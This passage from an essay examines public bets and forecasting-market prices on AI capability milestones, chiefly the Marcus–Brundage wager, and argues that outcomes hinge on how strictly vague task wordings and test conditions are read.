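In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of the five tasks from the 2022 offer before 2030, in which case Marcus would have lost if Musk had accepted. The individual forecasts were 99% for films, 99% for novels and 90% for proofs. The novel forecast came from 402 people and the Brundage forecast from 54, so the groups were different, but their forecasts don't imply that they disagreed about AI.

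Part of the difference comes from the deadlines. "Before 2030" allowed five years from January 2025, and the end of 2027 allowed three. If the chance of success is the same each year until success comes, a 90% chance over five years corresponds to a 75% chance over three, and a 99% chance corresponds to 94%.

The prize-calibre tasks account for more of it. Suppose a forecaster thought AI had a 90% chance at each of the other seven tasks by the end of 2027, and a 12% chance at each of books, screenplays and discoveries. If the tasks are independent, Brundage's chance of winning is

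0.478 × 0.319 + 0.372 × 0.040 + 0.124 × 0.002 ≈ 17%

In each product, the first number is the chance that AI manages exactly seven, six or five of the seven easier tasks, and the second is the chance that it then manages enough of the other three. This forecaster is very optimistic about films, novels, games and proofs, but still thinks Brundage will probably lose.

One reader who commented on the bet between Marcus and Brundage suggested that the books and screenplays could be feasible. Two people who agree about every other task on the list could still give Brundage very different chances of winning because they disagree about these.

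A forecast on a loosely worded question also includes a guess about how somebody will read it. If a Manifold trader in September 2025 was certain that AI had done five tasks on a generous reading and none on a strict one, and thought a generous reading had a 28% chance, the right price was 28%, even with no further progress in AI. Traders may instead have been thinking about new models, and it's impossible to tell which from the price alone.

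This also makes it hard to treat the forecasts as independent evidence about what AI can do. Traders on the same Manifold page gave only a 19% chance that Marcus would say before 2030 that AGI had been achieved. A trader could believe that AI would soon do most of what Marcus asked for and still expect him to remain unconvinced.

All the Metaculus figures above are nearly two years old, and most of the results relevant to the tasks came later. Manifold's probability for the looser version of the proof task rose from 70% in September 2024 to 83% in May 2026.

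### What the counts depend on

In 2022, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that nobody can agree on a definition of AGI, so people have to invent one each time the subject comes up. A list of tasks was supposed to avoid that, but much of the argument has moved to how each task should be defined.

Marcus and Alexander had already argued about something similar. Marcus offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him unrestricted access to GPT-4, then unreleased, he and Davis would find "lots of examples of failures" in its reasoning within a day. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he agreed that they would. He claimed instead that the next version of a model tends to fix the specific mistakes people complain about in the current one.

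Both sides could be right, since a system can improve a lot and still fail often enough for a critic to find plenty of examples. A system that answers 99% of questions correctly will still get about five wrong out of 500. Someone looking for AI's best results will find an impressive example for several of the ten tasks, while someone looking for failures will find them in nearly all ten. The critic has a stronger case on the tasks that include the word "reliably", but most of the ten don't.

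We can usually infer a lot about what else a person can do from one success. Daniel Litt told Be Giant that he had expected the same of AI in mathematics, imagining that a model able to write one paper good enough for the Annals of Mathematics could write any paper in the journal. He now says this is "definitely not true", because AI's best work covers "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. A single success is therefore weaker evidence of range in an AI system than in a person, so a judge has good reason to ask for several different successes.

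Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more general form of this point in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that claims of AGI confuse performance on individual, often well-known tasks with "intelligence writ large". This argument is in slight tension with a bet in which performance on individual tasks is supposed to be strong evidence of generality. Marcus can rightly reply that eight dissimilar tasks are much better evidence than one. But this reply works only if AI can do each task broadly, so he has a reason to read every task strictly.

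Whether a task counts as achieved also depends on the test conditions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure it with simulated vending machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers who deal with staff and suppliers. Most of the evidence on the ten tasks comes from clean work. For instance, MirrorCode gives the AI a working program to copy, while a hairdresser would give it a vague request and change her mind. Marcus suspected that Astra, like other recent models, would do best where a computer can check the answer, and later results in mathematics fit that well.

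Observers also differ on whether a task counts before an AI system has done it. Marcus counts demonstrated successes, as most people would. Under the bet, a task counts if success is technically feasible at modest cost, so his count could be accurate and still be too low. Somebody may well be able to build a system in a few weeks that writes good legal briefs, but nobody will know until a lawyer compares its briefs with human ones.

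Finished work rarely shows how much a person contributed. For example, *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's review of predictions for the year, covers a prediction that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a decent visual novel, a simple game in which the player chooses how a story continues. The game had to last two hours and be about as good as the "trashiest" ones that still find dozens of buyers on Steam, an online games shop. According to the review, the AI models Sol and Fable judged that this had probably already happened, because Steam sells games advertised as almost entirely made with AI. The forecaster suspected that the people behind most of those games had done more than write a paragraph, but the games themselves couldn't show whether they had. The judges of the 2024 bet will have the same trouble with any book, screenplay or discovery that they didn't commission.

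It matters who runs the test, partly because companies choose which successes to announce and critics tend to publish failures. In a 2022 comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader proposed that a small panel write questions about a film and a novel in advance and try them on people before giving them to an AI. The reader offered sample questions on "Jaws". Another commenter objected that the internet is full of analysis of famous films and books, so the panel would need much more obscure ones.

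The table applies these choices to two tasks, using the state of the evidence in December 2026.

| Choice | Proofs | Video games |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | Achieved, with Fermat's Last Theorem | Achieved, with Slay the Spire 2 |
| Success must be dependable | Unproven, since nobody has shown 20 papers in a row | Achieved for small turn-based puzzle games |
| Typical cases are enough | Probably achieved for papers close to existing libraries | Achieved, if puzzle games are typical |
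| "Arbitrary" or "almost any" means what it says | Not shown, since many papers use concepts that Lean's main library lacks | Not achieved, because of shooters and racing games |
| Feasible is enough | Probably achieved under the amended rule | Uncertain for real-time games |
| Only demonstrations count | No published run of the 20-paper test | Achieved only for some games that wait for the player |
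| Some human help is allowed | Fermat's Last Theorem counts, despite occasional instructions | Astra's 99.9% counts, with software that keeps its memory |
| No special help is allowed | Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't count | Astra scores 62.7% with the standard software |
| Developers may run the test | Achieved on the proofs they chose | Achieved on the games they chose |
| Somebody else must run it | Unproven | Still achieved for ARC Prize's private games |

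People disagree about the proof task mostly because they lack evidence. Testing AI on 20 papers chosen by outsiders would remove most of the doubt, and someone could do that at any time. More evidence would help less with video games. People can agree that AI learns small puzzle games quickly and that nobody has shown it learning a new racing game, and still disagree about whether it has mastered "almost any" game.

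If Marcus reads each disputed point strictly, he can conclude that neither of these two tasks has been achieved, while an enthusiast who reads each one loosely can conclude that both have. The text of the bet supports Marcus on "almost any" and on the 20 papers, but it supports the enthusiast on feasibility and on software tailored to the task.

### Bets that were easier to settle

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet on AI milestones to people who expected rapid progress. Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of seven events happened before 2026. The events listed on Manifold include a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator; a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions; and a single training run that used either more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations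 or hardware worth $1 billion.

By February 2025, ten months before the deadline, traders on Manifold gave Barnett and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning, and Barnett agreed that they would probably lose. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has praised concrete predictions that he thinks turned out poorly. Barnett and Besiroglu deserve the same credit, because they gave numbers that anyone can use to check how wrong they were.

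Their bet was easy to follow partly because it used numbers and partly because two events were enough to decide it against them. Some of the conditions were loose, such as a "credible estimate" of the cost of a training run, but nobody had to resolve those if two clear ones had been met. Brundage can't avoid the prize-calibre tasks, so he can't win without a ruling on some of the vaguest words in the agreement.

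In June 2022, Alexander made a bet about whether AI could draw complicated scenes correctly by June 2025. He and a reader agreed in advance on five descriptions, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The AI got ten attempts at each, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five, at least one picture had every detail right. He claimed victory within three months, but withdrew the claim after readers disputed the pictures. He claimed victory again in 2025 with a much better model. People could still disagree about whether a picture matched its description, but they were all using the same five descriptions.

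After ChatGPT earned a D on an exam that the economist Bryan Caplan had written for his students, he bet Barnett in January 2023 that AI wouldn't get As on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. A newer model got an A within months. Caplan had been grading students for years, so the bettors didn't have to define a standard, as they would for "competent" or "cogent", and they could compare the AI with his students.

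Exact conditions make a bet easier to settle, but they may not match the ordinary meaning of a term. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and a different Marcus, defines a crash by the end of 2026 as at least two of three things: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion. Anyone with the accounts can check these conditions. But AI companies' shares could lose half their value while all three companies' revenues stayed above these thresholds, and most people would call that a crash. The two bettors admit that a good definition was hard to find.

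Litt's bet had almost none of this precision. In March 2025 he posted a joke about inflated claims for AI, which led to a discussion and then a bet with Besiroglu, who had by then moved to the optimistic side. Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the Annals by itself. Litt staked three times as much against it, so he needed to be more than 75% sure to expect a profit. The terms also capped the computing cost at $100,000 per paper, which is similar to the 2024 bet's rule on feasibility but more limited.

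"As good as the Annals" is no more exact than "Pulitzer-caliber", but two details made it workable. The comparison was with papers from 2025, so the standard couldn't rise if AI filled the journals with better work. And Litt was the judge. Nobody could doubt a verdict from him in Besiroglu's favour, and he would have damaged his own reputation as a mathematician by refusing to recognise good mathematics, so the arrangement was fairer to Besiroglu than it might seem. Two other people have since made a $1,000 bet that depends entirely on whether Litt says, on the last day of 2030, that AI has produced interesting mathematical research.

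Litt conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months into a five-year bet. No AI-written paper had appeared in the Annals, and he said the condition still hadn't been met. He conceded because OpenAI had published solutions to ten long-standing problems, which led him to expect that the condition would be met very soon. He had thought the models lacked certain abilities that mathematicians need, but it turned out they could acquire some of them quickly and do without others.

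Either Marcus or Brundage could end their bet early in the same way. Marcus is unlikely to do so while he counts no tasks as achieved. Brundage has the simpler decision, because he only has to accept that any three of the ten tasks will still be out of reach at the end of 2027.
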